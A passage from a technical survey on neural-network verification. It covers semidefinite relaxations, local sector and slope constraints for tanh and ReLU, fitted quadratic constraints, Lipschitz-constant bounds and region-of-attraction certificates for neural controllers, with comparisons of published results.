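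The size of the semidefinite program makes it hard to solve. Splitting each pre-activation into two variables roughly doubles the number of rows for hidden neurons, and every pair of variables has its own inequality. In a timing test on networks with $k$ hidden layers of $k$ neurons, the standard solver ran out of memory with only 121 hidden neurons ($k=11$).

Zhang and colleagues address this by writing the lifted matrix as $FF^\top$, where $F$ has only two columns. The number of unknowns then grows in proportion to the number of variables instead of its square, and the matrix is automatically positive semidefinite. But the problem is no longer convex, so a solver may stop at a local optimum, whose value is not a certified bound.

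Proving that a solution is globally optimal requires multipliers. In earlier work of this kind, the solution determined them uniquely, so its optimality was easy to check. Here, so many nonnegativity constraints are active at once that many sets of multipliers fit the same solution. The set the solver returns may fail to prove optimality even when the solution is optimal, so Zhang and colleagues search all the sets that fit for the one whose certificate matrix has the largest minimum eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue is nonnegative, the solution is globally optimal and its value is a certified bound.

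The two-column version reached the optimum of the relaxation in 84 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the configuration. The search never accepted a suboptimal solution, but in 0.075 percent of cases it timed out on a solution that matched the exact value. The search is currently a semidefinite program of the same dimension as the original relaxation, so the complete procedure does not scale better than solving the relaxation directly.

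Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the relaxation remains nearly exact on larger, trained networks. Until someone tests this, the best evidence for networks with hundreds of neurons comes from the layer-based programs. Local cuts in these programs raise verified shares considerably, but with the triangle cut on $9\times200$, the certified share is still 49 percentage points below the attack limit.

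## Local sectors and fitted curves for tanh and other smooth activations

Three global constraints describe the ReLU graph exactly, so a ReLU neuron's interval only limits which part of the graph the neuron can reach. The graphs of tanh, the sigmoid and other smooth activation functions do not run along the edges of a sector, so for these functions the interval also changes the shape of the constraint.

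### Why finitely many quadratics leave a gap

No finite set of quadratic inequalities in $x$ and $z$ holds on the tanh graph and nowhere else. If such a set existed, at least one inequality would have to be an equality at each point of the graph, since otherwise they would all still hold slightly off the curve. Some nonzero quadratic $q$ in the set would then be zero at infinitely many points of a bounded piece of the graph. Because $q(x,\tanh x)$ is an analytic function of $x$, it would be zero for every $x$. Since $\tanh x$ approaches $\pm 1$ exponentially fast as $x \to \pm\infty$, the polynomials $q(x,1)$ and $q(x,-1)$ would also be zero everywhere. So $q$ would be a nonzero multiple of $z^2-1$, which is impossible because $z^2-1$ is not zero at the origin, which lies on the graph.

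The same argument works on any interval, so a finite set of local quadratics is inexact too. An infinite set is enough, however. The chord between any two points of the tanh graph has a slope between 0 and 1, so for every centre $c$ the constraint

$$(z-\tanh c)\big((x-c)-(z-\tanh c)\big)\ge0$$

holds at every real $x$. At $x=c$ the left-hand side is $-(z-\tanh c)^2$, which forces $z=\tanh c$. One such constraint for each $c$ therefore gives the exact curve. A verifier can afford only a few of them, and the neuron's interval helps it choose where to put them and how narrow to make them.

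### The local sector

To the right of zero tanh is concave, so the line from the origin to the curve gets flatter as $x$ grows. Its slope, $\tanh(x)/x$, falls from 1 towards 0, and by symmetry the same happens on the left. If the interval $[l,u]$ contains zero, the curve lies in the sector with slopes

$$\alpha=\min\left(\frac{\tanh l}{l},\frac{\tanh u}{u}\right),\qquad\beta=1.$$

On $[-1,1]$ the lower slope rises from its global value of 0 to $\tanh(1)\approx0.762$, which removes 76 percent of the sector's height at every $x$. The upper slope must stay at 1 because tanh has slope 1 at zero.

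Fazlyab and colleagues give this formula and a second one for intervals on one side of zero. For negative intervals, the second formula swaps $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but this doesn't change the constraint, because it is a product and the order of its factors doesn't matter.

To see the effect in the semidefinite program, write $m=\tfrac12(1+\alpha)$ and $\delta=\tfrac12(1-\alpha)$. The sector constraint is the same as $(z-mx)^2\le\delta^2x^2$. With $a$ and $X$ again standing for the mean and second moment of $x$, it follows that

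$$\big|Y[z]-ma\big|\le\delta\sqrt X.$$

For a ReLU, the interval limits only $X$, but for tanh it also shrinks $\delta$. If a pre-activation has mean zero and interval $[-r,r]$, the global sector allows an output error of $r/2$, while the local sector allows $\tfrac12(r-\tanh r)$, which is about $r^3/6$ when $r$ is small. At $r=1$ these errors are $0.5$ and $0.119$, and at $r=0.1$ they are $0.05$ and $0.00017$.

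The local sector doesn't tighten the upper bound on the neuron's output. It shares the edge $z=x$ with the global sector, so on $[-1,1]$ both allow $z=1$, although the output never exceeds $\tanh(1)\approx 0.762$. The constraint $z^2\le\tanh^2(1)$ limits the output to its true range, so a verifier needs both this constraint and the local sector.

### How much of the gain needs a region

A single tanh neuron on $[-1,1]$ shows what improved global constraints could achieve. The true maximum of $x-z$, the amount by which the output falls short of the input, is $1-\tanh(1)\approx0.238$.

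| Constraints, in addition to $x^2\le1$ | Certified bound |
|---|---|
| Global sector and $z^2\le1$ | 1 |
| The same, plus a global sector centred at $x=1$ | 0.488 |
| $z\ge x-0.265x^2$ (global) | 0.265 |
| Local sector | 0.238 |

The standard global pair allows $z=0$ at $x=1$, so the bound is 1. A sector centred at $x=1$ excludes that point, but the program can still reach $0.488$ with a pre-activation mean of $\tfrac12$ and second moment of 1.

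The parabola in the third row lies on or below the tanh graph at every real $x$, so it is a global constraint. On this interval it does nearly as well as the local sector. No other global constraint can do noticeably better, because a tanh neuron whose pre-activation is $1.605$ with probability $0.388$ and $0$ otherwise satisfies every global constraint, has $x^2\le1$ on average, and has a mean shortfall of $0.265$.

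Knowing the region matters more on narrower intervals. On $[-0.1,0.1]$, the standard pair gives a bound of $0.1$, the best global constraint gives $0.00265$, and the local sector gives $0.00033$. The better shape of the global constraint improves the bound by a factor of 38, and the local sector's use of the region improves it by a further factor of 8.

### Sectors centred on another point

A sector through the origin suits a neuron whose interval is roughly symmetric about zero. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, define an offset local sector, whose two lines meet at another point $(c,\tanh c)$ of the graph:

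$$\big(z-\tanh c-\alpha(x-c)\big)\big(\beta(x-c)-(z-\tanh c)\big)\ge0\quad\text{for }x\in[l,u].$$

The tightest valid $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the smallest and largest slopes of the chords from the centre to the curve within the interval.

For a tanh neuron with inputs in $[1,3]$, the sector through the origin has slopes $0.332$ and $0.762$, so its height is $0.43$ at $x=1$ and $1.29$ at $x=3$. The sector centred at $c=2$ has slopes $0.031$ and $0.202$, so its height is zero at $x=2$ and $0.17$ at both ends of the interval.

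In general, the sector's height at $x$ is $(\beta-\alpha)|x-c|$. A centre inside the interval keeps $|x-c|$ small, and the two slopes are closer together away from zero, where tanh is straighter. But a badly placed centre can give a taller sector than the origin does. On $[-1,1]$, the sector centred at $0.8$ reaches a height of $0.69$, compared with $0.24$ for the sector centred at the origin.

The upper slope $\beta$ needs as much care as the lower one. Yin and colleagues' explicit formula sets $\beta=1$, which is valid, but they note that it can be tightened. With this choice, the sector centred at 2 is $0.97$ high at $x=1$, almost six times the smallest possible height.

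All this also applies to the sigmoid, which equals $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh(x/2)$. Its natural sector is centred at $(0,\tfrac12)$ and has an upper slope of $\tfrac14$ and, on $[-1,1]$, a lower slope of $0.231$.

### Networks used as controllers

Yin and colleagues need offset sectors to prove that a physical system controlled by a neural network returns to a resting state after a disturbance. The proof needs constraints centred on each neuron's pre-activation at rest, which may not be zero.

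Let $s_k$ be the system's state at time step $k$, measured relative to equilibrium. The state evolves as $s_{k+1}=As_k+Bu_k$, where $u_k$ is the network's output for the input $s_k$. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system returns to equilibrium, and the aim is to find a large ellipsoid $\{s:s^\top Ps\le1\}$ inside it.

Because no input set is given in advance for this problem, the verifier assumes a range for the first-layer pre-activations, say within $r_i$ of the resting value for neuron $i$. Interval propagation extends these ranges to the deeper layers, giving each neuron its local sector. The verifier then solves a semidefinite program to find a matrix $P$ and multipliers that meet two conditions.

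A matrix inequality ensures that $s^\top Ps$ decreases at every step at which the sector constraints hold. The other condition keeps the ellipsoid inside the region where they hold. With $W_i$ denoting the weights of first-layer neuron $i$, it is

$$W_iP^{-1}W_i^\top\le r_i^2\qquad\text{for every }i.$$

The left-hand side is the square of the largest change in the neuron's pre-activation over the ellipsoid. The proof is by induction. If a state is in the ellipsoid, its pre-activations are in the assumed range, so the sectors are valid. Then $s^\top Ps$ decreases, so the next state is also in the ellipsoid. Without the containment condition, the system could leave the assumed range after a few steps, and the sectors would no longer be valid.

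Yin and colleagues say the global sector is often too coarse for this task, but they report no run with it. Any such run would fail in their two examples. The global sector has $\alpha=0$, so $z=0$ satisfies it at every pre-activation. A certificate would therefore also have to cover a network whose neurons always output zero, which reduces the system to $s_{k+1}=As_k$. If the system doesn't return to rest without control, no suitable $P$ exists. Neither example does, since one is an inverted pendulum, which falls over, and the other is a car that has drifted sideways in its lane and won't drift back.

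Yin and colleagues used local sectors to certify both controllers, each a tanh network with two layers of 32 neurons. For the pendulum, they assumed first-layer pre-activations within $\pm0.1$, where the lower slope is $0.997$ and the first layer is therefore almost linear. For the car, they also allowed for errors in the steering actuator and assumed a range of $\pm0.6$ (lower slope $0.895$). The program remained feasible up to $\pm0.67$ (slope $0.873$). Extra constraints on how each neuron's output changes from one time step to the next raised this limit to $\pm1.4$ (slope $0.632$). At $\pm0.6$, these constraints enlarged the certified ellipsoid's volume by a factor of about 1.9, based on the determinants they report.

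Narrowing the range tightens the sectors but leaves less room for the ellipsoid, a trade-off that doesn't arise in ordinary verification. Yin and colleagues suggest trying a grid of ranges and keeping the one that gives the largest certified region.

Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and Siami (2025), in *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems*, apply a local sector to the network as a whole. They restrict attention to positive systems, whose states never become negative, and to networks without biases. For a single measured quantity $y$ and a single control output, they propagate linear bounds through the layers to get

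$$\gamma_1y\le f(y)\le\gamma_2y\qquad\text{for }0\le y\le\bar y.$$

The feedback system is stable within this range if two matrices, one for each slope, pass simple tests.

Their example has two states and is unstable without control. It needs a network whose slopes lie between $-3$ and $-1.276$, and their trained network satisfies this up to $\bar y=12.2$. But the certified region reaches only $y=5.12$, less than half as far, because a trajectory that starts higher might rise above $12.2$ before it settles. The region is still larger than the one they obtain with the method of Yin and colleagues, and the computation took half a millisecond instead of about a second.

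This is one small example from a special class of systems, so it is weak evidence about controllers in general. Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues also give a larger estimate, using a quadratic function that must decrease on the region's boundary. Their algorithm checks this only at sampled boundary points, so that estimate is not proven. *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies local sectors to controllers that receive new measurements only when a triggering rule is met, so the size of the certified region also depends on that rule.

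### Quadratics fitted to the curve

A sector has straight edges, but a quadratic constraint can also have curved edges, such as a parabola or a hyperbola, which follow tanh more closely. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, by Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, fits such constraints to samples and then proves that they hold.

Each candidate is a quadratic $q(x,z)$ with six coefficients. The fit requires $q$ to be at least a small positive margin at sample points on the graph and at most minus that margin at chosen points off it. It allows but penalises violations, and also penalises large coefficients, much as a support vector machine does when it separates two classes. The points off the graph determine where the constraint is tight.

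For tanh, Khalife and colleagues fit four candidate constraints on overlapping pieces of the left half of the curve, two to bound it from above and two from below. Since tanh is odd, changing the signs of both $x$ and $z$ gives four more. The ninth is $z^2\le1$.

Samples prove nothing about the points between them, so each candidate still needs a proof. A sum-of-squares certificate provides one, but it works with polynomials, which tanh is not. Khalife and colleagues therefore split $[-20,20]$ into ten pieces and approximate tanh on each by a polynomial $p$ with a proved error limit $\varepsilon$. On a piece $[c,d]$, the graph lies in the band where

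$$g_1=(x-c)(d-x),\qquad g_2=\varepsilon-(z-p(x)),\qquad g_3=\varepsilon+(z-p(x))$$

are all nonnegative. A solver then looks for polynomials $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\sigma_3$, each a sum of squares, such that

$$q-\sigma_1g_1-\sigma_2g_2-\sigma_3g_3$$

is also a sum of squares. If it finds them, $q$ is nonnegative throughout the band and therefore on the graph. This is again a semidefinite program, but it involves only two variables and has to be solved only once. The same nine constraints then serve every tanh neuron whose pre-activation stays in $[-20,20]$.

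Inserting them into DeepSDP is simple. Each constraint gets its own nonnegative multiplier for each neuron, and the matrix inequality keeps its form.

### Results on random tanh networks

Khalife and colleagues tested the nine constraints on random tanh networks with 10, 20 or 40 inputs, two, four or six hidden layers, and 16, 32 or 64 neurons per layer. They tested 100 networks for each of the 27 architectures. The inputs ranged over $[-1,1]$, and they used interval propagation to confirm that every pre-activation stayed within $[-20,20]$. For comparison, they solved the same semidefinite program with only the two generic constraints, the global sector and $z^2\le1$.

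The generic constraints gave output intervals 38.7 to 94.8 percent wider than the fitted constraints did, depending on the architecture, and took 40 to 95 percent less time. The table shows interval widths relative to the fitted constraints for eight of the architectures. α-CROWN is the member of the CROWN family that tunes the slopes of its lines, and CORA is a tool that propagates zonotopes (linear images of cubes) through the network.

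| Inputs | Layers × width | Generic | α-CROWN | CORA | Time, fitted | Time, generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 × 16 | +72.4% | −1.5% | +15.8% | 0.59 s | 0.36 s |
| 10 | 6 × 16 | +94.7% | −24.5% | +10.7% | 3.66 s | 0.65 s |
| 10 | 2 × 64 | +87.7% | +2.0% | +25.1% | 10.82 s | 1.28 s |
| 10 | 6 × 64 | +87.7% | +10.1% | +22.4% | 300.8 s | 14.6 s |
| 40 | 2 × 16 | +38.7% | +2.6% | +15.7% | 1.65 s | 0.43 s |
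| 40 | 6 × 16 | +93.3% | −13.8% | +10.0% | 6.29 s | 0.84 s |
| 40 | 2 × 64 | +73.0% | +18.7% | +22.7% | 17.67 s | 2.55 s |
| 40 | 6 × 64 | +84.4% | +24.8% | +29.1% | 378.0 s | 17.6 s |

With 16 neurons per layer, α-CROWN's intervals were on average 7.9 percent narrower than those from the fitted constraints. With 64 neurons per layer, they were wider on every architecture, by up to 26.6 percent. α-CROWN took about 22 seconds on the largest networks, but this is not directly comparable with the semidefinite program's time because only α-CROWN ran on a graphics card. CORA's intervals were 10.0 to 36.4 percent wider than those from the fitted constraints, but it took at most 0.13 seconds and was about 3,000 times faster than the semidefinite program on the largest architecture.

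With the generic constraints, the semidefinite program gave looser bounds than both α-CROWN and CORA in every row of the table. The coupling between neurons, which gives semidefinite programs their advantage on ReLU networks, did not make up for a poor description of each activation function.

Khalife and colleagues also bounded the outputs of a trained controller for a fixed-wing aircraft in 360 directions. The controller has 27 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 tanh neurons and four outputs. The fitted constraints gave bounds 1.2 percent tighter on average than α-CROWN and 6.4 percent tighter than NNV, a tool that propagates star sets. Computing the bounds took 28.5 seconds with the fitted constraints, 3.6 with α-CROWN and 18.6 with NNV. That is 0.08 seconds per program for the fitted constraints, whereas programs for random networks of similar size took several seconds, and Khalife and colleagues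 don't explain the difference. The advantage over α-CROWN was much smaller than on the wide random networks. The paper includes no run with the generic constraints, so the example doesn't show how much fitting improved the bounds for a trained network.

### What the comparison measures

The gain of 39 to 95 percent is poor evidence for the value of local constraints, because the fitted quadratics use the same wide interval for every neuron. Their proofs cover only $[-20,20]$, and on 70 percent of that interval tanh is within $0.00002$ of $1$ or $-1$. A neuron confined to $[-0.1,0.1]$ gets the same nine constraints as one that ranges over $[-15,15]$. The paper also counts nine multipliers per neuron with the fitted family and two without it, which suggests that neither run included the neurons' own intervals as constraints.

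The gain therefore comes mostly from having more constraints with better shapes. That fits the single-neuron example, where a parabola valid at every real $x$ lowered the bound from 1 to $0.265$ and the local sector improved on that bound only slightly.

Another experiment in the paper, on a car's active suspension, separates the two effects better. The suspension's actuator force is limited to 100 newtons. This limit acts as a saturation function, which follows its input up to a threshold and then stays flat. Khalife and colleagues compared their fitted constraints with a sector that they had already tightened locally. Both programs compute an ellipsoid that the system's state cannot leave. The ellipsoid from the fitted constraints lay inside the other and, judging by the reported determinants, had less than a tenth of its volume. Better-shaped constraints can therefore help a lot even when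 the alternative is also restricted to a local region. However, the two programs encode the saturation differently, so the fit may not account for the whole difference.

### Fitting to each neuron's own interval

In *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification*, Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022) describe a single global sector for the sigmoid as very conservative. They replace it with two sectors for each neuron, based on that neuron's own interval, with one centred at $x_m$ and the other at $-x_m$. In the right-hand sector, the lower line runs from the centre to the curve at the neuron's upper limit, and the upper line is tangent to the curve. These lines have the smallest and largest chord slopes, so each sector is an offset local sector with both slopes tightened.

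For a tanh neuron on $[-2,2]$, the sectors centred at $\pm1$ both have slopes $0.202$ and $0.816$. Their intersection has an area of about $0.81$, compared with $2.07$ for the local sector through the origin. The origin-centred sector is still tighter near zero. At zero its height is $0$, while the intersection has height $0.11$. Fazlyab and colleagues illustrate the same idea with three intersecting sectors.

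Newton and Papachristodoulou report better accuracy and solving times than other methods for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks. Besides using two sectors, their framework differs from DeepSDP in that it can use polynomials as multipliers, can multiply constraints together, and splits the large matrix into smaller ones according to the layers. The overall improvement therefore doesn't show how much the two sectors contribute.

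Using two sectors doubles the number of sector constraints, but even with an output interval each neuron has only three constraints, compared with nine in the fitted family. On the largest networks that Khalife and colleagues tested, going from two constraints per neuron to nine raised the computing time from 17.6 to 378 seconds.

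## Local slopes and bounds on how fast the output can change

The constraints so far describe one run of the network at a time. A verifier can also compare two runs and bound how far apart their outputs can be. The Lipschitz constant of $f$ on a set $\mathcal X$ is the smallest $L$ such that

$$\|f(x^0)-f(y^0)\|\le L\,\|x^0-y^0\|\qquad\text{for all }x^0,y^0\in\mathcal X,$$

with Euclidean length on both sides. It is global if $\mathcal X$ is the whole input space and local if $\mathcal X$ is, say, a ball around one image. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so semidefinite programs compute an upper bound.

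Such a bound gives a robustness certificate. Suppose a classifier's score for the right class $y$ exceeds every other score by at least $m$ at the input $x^0$. The difference between two scores can change at most $\sqrt2$ times as fast as the whole output vector, so for every wrong class $j$

$$f_y(x^0+\delta)-f_j(x^0+\delta)\ge m-\sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|.$$

The label therefore cannot change while $\|\delta\|<m/(\sqrt2L)$. If $L$ holds only on a ball of radius $\epsilon$, the certified radius is the smaller of $\epsilon$ and $m/(\sqrt2L)$.

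### Constraints on pairs of runs

An incremental quadratic constraint is a quadratic inequality in $\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$, the differences in one neuron's pre-activation and output between the two runs. An example is the slope constraint from the table of global constraints, which holds everywhere for ReLU and tanh with lower slope $\alpha=0$ and upper slope $\beta=1$. The best-known program built on this constraint is LipSDP, from *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, still presents LipSDP with one slope range that must hold for all real pre-activations. *LipKernel* (2024) uses the range $[0,1]$ for convolutional networks.

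*Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab, 2020) requires the constraint to hold only for pre-activations in a stated region, so each neuron can have its own slope bounds $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For a smooth activation function, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the smallest and largest derivatives on the neuron's interval, because by the mean value theorem the slope of every chord equals the derivative at some point between its endpoints.

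| Activation | Interval | Slopes |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $[1,3]$ | exactly 1 |
| ReLU | $[-3,-1]$ | exactly 0 |
| ReLU | $[-0.01,3]$ | 0 to 1 |
| tanh | $[-0.1,0.1]$ | 0.990 to 1 |
| tanh | $[-1,1]$ | 0.420 to 1 |
| tanh | $[1,3]$ | 0.010 to 0.420 |

Local bounds on the input do not narrow the slope range of an unstable ReLU neuron, however little of its interval lies below zero. For tanh on $[-1,1]$, the slope range is wider than the local sector, which starts at 0.762, because the slope range covers chords between any two points on the curve, not only those through the origin. When one of the two runs stays fixed, for example at the resting state of a controlled system, only chords from that point matter, and the constraint becomes the offset sector of Yin and colleagues.

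To prove that $L\le\sqrt\rho$, the program looks for multipliers $\lambda_i\ge0$ such that

$$\|\Delta f\|^2-\rho\|\Delta x^0\|^2-\sum_i\lambda_i(\Delta z_i-\alpha_i\Delta x_i)(\Delta z_i-\beta_i\Delta x_i)\le0$$

for all values of $\Delta x^0$ and the $\Delta z_i$. Each $\Delta x_i$ is a weighted sum of the differences in the previous layer, so the left-hand side is a quadratic form and the condition is a matrix inequality. As in DeepSDP, a solution proves the bound, here $\|\Delta f\|^2\le\rho\|\Delta x^0\|^2$ for any two runs within the region. The slope range of neuron $i$ appears in two coefficients, $-\lambda_i\alpha_i\beta_i$ on $\Delta x_i^2$ and $\lambda_i(\alpha_i+\beta_i)$ on $\Delta x_i\Delta z_i$. The biases cancel in the differences, so they can affect the bound only through the neuron bounds that determine the slopes.

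DeepSDP's pairwise constraints have no valid counterpart for bounding how fast the output can change. Suppose two neurons' pre-activations each change by 1 between two runs, with one neuron active in both runs and the other inactive in both. Their outputs then change by 1 and 0. The output changes differ although the pre-activation changes are equal, which no finite slope allows. A version of LipSDP with such pair terms is therefore invalid, and *ECLipsE* (2024) builds on the version with a separate multiplier for each neuron.

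### A network with one fixed slope

Take one input $x$ and two ReLU neurons,

$$z_1=\max(0,x),\qquad z_2=\max(0,2-x),\qquad f=2z_1+z_2.$$

Globally, both neurons have slopes in $[0,1]$. The program certifies $L\le2$, which is exact because the second neuron is off for $x>2$, so $f=2x$ there.

On $[-1,1]$ the second pre-activation stays in $[1,3]$, so its slope is exactly 1 and $\Delta z_2=-\Delta x$. The first neuron is still unstable and keeps the range $[0,1]$. Then $\Delta f=2\Delta z_1-\Delta x$, and

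$$\Delta x^2-\Delta f^2=-4\,\Delta z_1(\Delta z_1-\Delta x)\ge0.$$

The certified constant falls from 2 to 1. This is again exact, since $f=|x|+2$ on this interval.

The matrix inequality encodes a fixed slope as a squared equation, which requires an ever larger multiplier, as it did for fixed-sign neurons in DeepSDP. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, found that solvers can return extremely large multipliers for fixed-slope neurons, which makes later layers numerically unstable. They solve for the other neurons first, then give the fixed-slope ones a moderately large multiplier, 100 times the average in their experiments. If every neuron in a layer has a fixed slope, they merge the layer into the next one.

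### Local against global slopes

Hashemi and colleagues made the cleanest comparison because they used the same program with different slope ranges. They tested a robustly trained ReLU network for handwritten digits, with hidden layers of 100, 50 and 50 neurons. For one image, the global constant was at most 14.38, and the local constant was at most 6.75 on a box in which each pixel could change by 0.059.

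The certified change per pixel slightly more than doubled, from 0.028 to 0.059. Both figures include a factor of $\sqrt{784}=28$ to convert Euclidean distance into a limit on each pixel. The test covers only one image, and Hashemi and colleagues give no run times.

Xu and Sivaranjani tested deeper networks with a faster method. Their earlier method, ECLipsE, replaces the large matrix inequality with one small program per layer, so computing time grows roughly in proportion to depth. At each layer, the local version also bounds the Lipschitz constant $L_i$ of each pre-activation as a function of the input. For an input ball of radius $r$, the pre-activation then stays within $rL_i$ of its value at the centre, and this interval determines the neuron's slope range. Narrower slope ranges in early layers give smaller constants, and so narrower ranges, in later layers.

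They ran both versions on 20 random ReLU networks with five inputs and a ball of radius 1. The table shows results for five of these networks, along with results from the full LipSDP program, which optimizes the multipliers of all layers together.

| Layers × width | ECLipsE, global | ECLipsE, local | LipSDP, global |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 40 | 4.94 (4.8 s) | 4.57 (7.3 s) | 3.77 (7.4 s) |
| 15 × 10 | 28.3 (10.7 s) | 35.0 (15.1 s) | 8.26 (1.0 s) |
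| 20 × 40 | 10.6 (22.8 s) | 0.17 (32.2 s) | 3.19 (51.1 s) |
| 20 × 60 | 4.85 (36.5 s) | 3.83 (55.3 s) | 1.6 (211 s) |
| 25 × 60 | 34.2 (43.6 s) | 0.002 (35.8 s) | 7.95 (417 s) |

Local slopes lowered the ECLipsE bound on 17 of the 20 networks, in some cases by a factor of thousands, but raised it on the other three. The bound can rise because ECLipsE chooses each layer's multipliers before it reaches the later layers. Xu and Sivaranjani prove that a narrower slope range cannot loosen the bound, but only when the multipliers are optimal.

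A single neuron with $f=z$ shows why this matters. With slopes in $[0,1]$, the multiplier 2 proves $L^2\le1$. If the range narrows to $[\tfrac12,1]$, the same multiplier proves only $L^2\le1.25$, and the program needs a multiplier of 4 to get back to 1. (Xu and Sivaranjani's printed proof keeps the multipliers fixed, which this example rules out, but the theorem holds if each neuron's multiplier can be chosen afresh.)

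Global LipSDP gave a tighter bound than local ECLipsE on 11 of the 20 networks, so good multipliers often mattered more than local slopes. The full program with local slopes would be at least as tight as both, but Xu and Sivaranjani don't report that combination.

They also tested 20 larger networks, with 30 to 70 layers and the activation function ELU, which equals $x$ for positive $x$ and levels off exponentially for negative $x$. The local bound fell below 0.01 on 12 of them, while the global ECLipsE bounds ranged from 0.7 to about 97,000. On the other eight, the local bound was between 7 and 78 percent of the global bound. For example, on a network with 60 layers of 100 neurons, local slopes lowered the bound from 12,623 to 6,496 and raised the computing time from 550 to 1,109 seconds.

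These ELU results need some caution because the paper's explicit formulas for the slope ranges of ELU and tanh contain errors. Its general rule for slope ranges is correct, but the paper doesn't specify whether the code uses that rule or the formulas. On $[-1,1]$, the tanh formula gives 0.42 as the only possible slope, although the slope at zero is 1. A verifier that used this formula could certify a false bound.

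### How the advantage fades as the region grows

In another test, Xu and Sivaranjani varied the radius of the input ball on three random networks with 128 neurons per layer. The networks used leaky ReLU, which has slope 0.01 below zero and 1 above it.

| Radius | 5 layers | 30 layers | 60 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | $1.8\times10^6$ | $1.7\times10^{14}$ |
| 1 | 9.2 | $9.4\times10^5$ | $1.4\times10^{14}$ |
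| 0.2 | 1.6 | $8.5\times10^4$ | $9.3\times10^{11}$ |
| 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.0090 | $2.9\times10^{-5}$ |
| 0.008 | 0.30 | 0.0021 | $1.1\times10^{-5}$ |
| 0.0016 | 0.235 | 0.0022 | $6.3\times10^{-6}$ |
| 0.00032 | 0.235 | 0.0015 | $6.3\times10^{-6}$ |
| Derivative at the centre | 0.235 | 0.0015 | $6.3\times10^{-6}$ |

The last row is the size of the network's derivative at the centre of the ball. The true constant cannot be smaller, so the bounds at the smallest radius are essentially exact. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) notes that an algorithm can compute local constants to any accuracy in polynomial time when the radius is small enough, but that bound propagation becomes uninformative on large domains. In the two deeper networks, the bounds change abruptly between radii 0.04 and 0.2, probably because wider slope ranges in one layer widen the intervals in the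 next.

For ReLU, local slope ranges give no advantage once every neuron is unstable, because all the ranges are then $[0,1]$ and the local program is the same as the global one. For tanh, the advantage shrinks gradually. Hashemi and colleagues found that on random tanh networks, the ratio of the local to the global bound approached 1 as the input box grew.

Trained networks show the same pattern. Xu and Sivaranjani computed local constants for 20 images on a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 ELU neurons, trained to keep its derivatives small. At radius 0.5, the bound was 59.96 for every image, which suggests that the slopes no longer contained any local information. The average bound fell to about 50 at radius 0.031, 36 at 0.016 and 7.4 at 0.004.

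The certified radius cannot exceed the radius of the ball, so the smallest ball does not give the best certificate. At a ball radius of 0.004, this limit determined the certified radius for 19 of the 20 images. Choosing the best of eight balls for each image gave an average certified radius of 0.0122, about 6.1 times the radius from the simplest global bound, the product of the layers' matrix norms. But the constant at radius 0.5 already improves on that product by a factor of 3.9, so local slopes account for only the remaining factor of about 1.6.

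### Why a smaller constant may not prove the claim

A Lipschitz constant limits the size of a change but not its direction. In the example with $f=|x|+2$ on $[-1,1]$, the output at $x=0$ is 2, so the global constant of 2 bounds the output to $[0,4]$ and the local constant of 1 bounds it to $[1,3]$. The true range is $[2,3]$. Neither bound is enough to prove $f\ge1.5$, and the local constant cannot be reduced further because 1 is exact. The ordinary ReLU conditions are enough, because adding $z_1\ge0$ and $z_1\ge x$ gives $2z_1-x\ge0$, and hence $f\ge2$.

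The Lipschitz constant also counts output changes that can't affect the label. For example, if a classifier's two scores are $10x+1$ and $10x$, the label never changes, but the Lipschitz constant is $10\sqrt2$, so the certified radius is only $0.05$. Bounding the difference between the scores directly gives a constant of zero and an unbounded certified radius, but a classifier with ten classes then needs a separate semidefinite program for each of the nine wrong classes.

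A local Lipschitz constant has to hold for every pair of inputs in the region, whereas a robustness certificate compares each input only with the original image. For example, an unstable ReLU neuron may have pre-activations in $[-1,3]$ and a pre-activation of 1 at the original image. Chords from that point have slopes between $\tfrac12$ and 1, but the Lipschitz program must allow slopes from 0 to 1.

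These losses may explain part of the gap between certificates and attacks. On Xu and Sivaranjani's regularised digit classifier, an attack of radius 0.5 succeeded on only 4.25 percent of test images, yet the average certified radius was about one-fortieth of that radius. A stronger attack might succeed on some of the remaining images, so the comparison does not measure exactly how loose the certificate is.

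## Balls and ellipsoids around whole layers

An interval, a sector or a slope range describes one neuron at a time. If the permitted inputs form a Euclidean ball, such descriptions lose a lot, because the ball limits the neurons of a layer jointly: the further one pre-activation moves from its centre, the less room the others have. The local constraint that expresses this is

$$\rho^2-\|x-\hat x\|^2\ge0,$$

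where $x$ is the vector of all $n$ pre-activations in the layer, $\hat x$ is the centre of the ball and $\rho$ its radius. It is a single quadratic inequality for the whole layer, with a single multiplier.

### The ball and the box around it

The smallest box that contains the ball gives neuron $i$ the interval $[\hat x_i-\rho,\hat x_i+\rho]$. Its corners lie at distance $\sqrt n\,\rho$ from the centre, so for 100 neurons the box reaches ten times as far as the ball. The same factor appears in the second moments. Adding up the $n$ interval constraints gives

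$$n\rho^2-\|x-\hat x\|^2\ge0,$$

which lets the total squared deviation be $n$ times what the ball allows.

If the input to the two-neuron network with $x_1=s+t$ and $x_2=s-t$ ranges over the disc $s^2+t^2\le1$ instead of a square, the pre-activations fill a disc of radius $\sqrt2$, because $x_1^2+x_2^2=2(s^2+t^2)$. Each pre-activation then has the exact interval $[-\sqrt2,\sqrt2]$. The true maximum of $z_1+z_2$ is 2. The linear relaxation's two upper lines, $z_i\le\tfrac12(x_i+\sqrt2)$, add up to $s+\sqrt2$, which certifies an upper bound of only $2.41$. Better neuron bounds cannot improve this, because the intervals are already exact.

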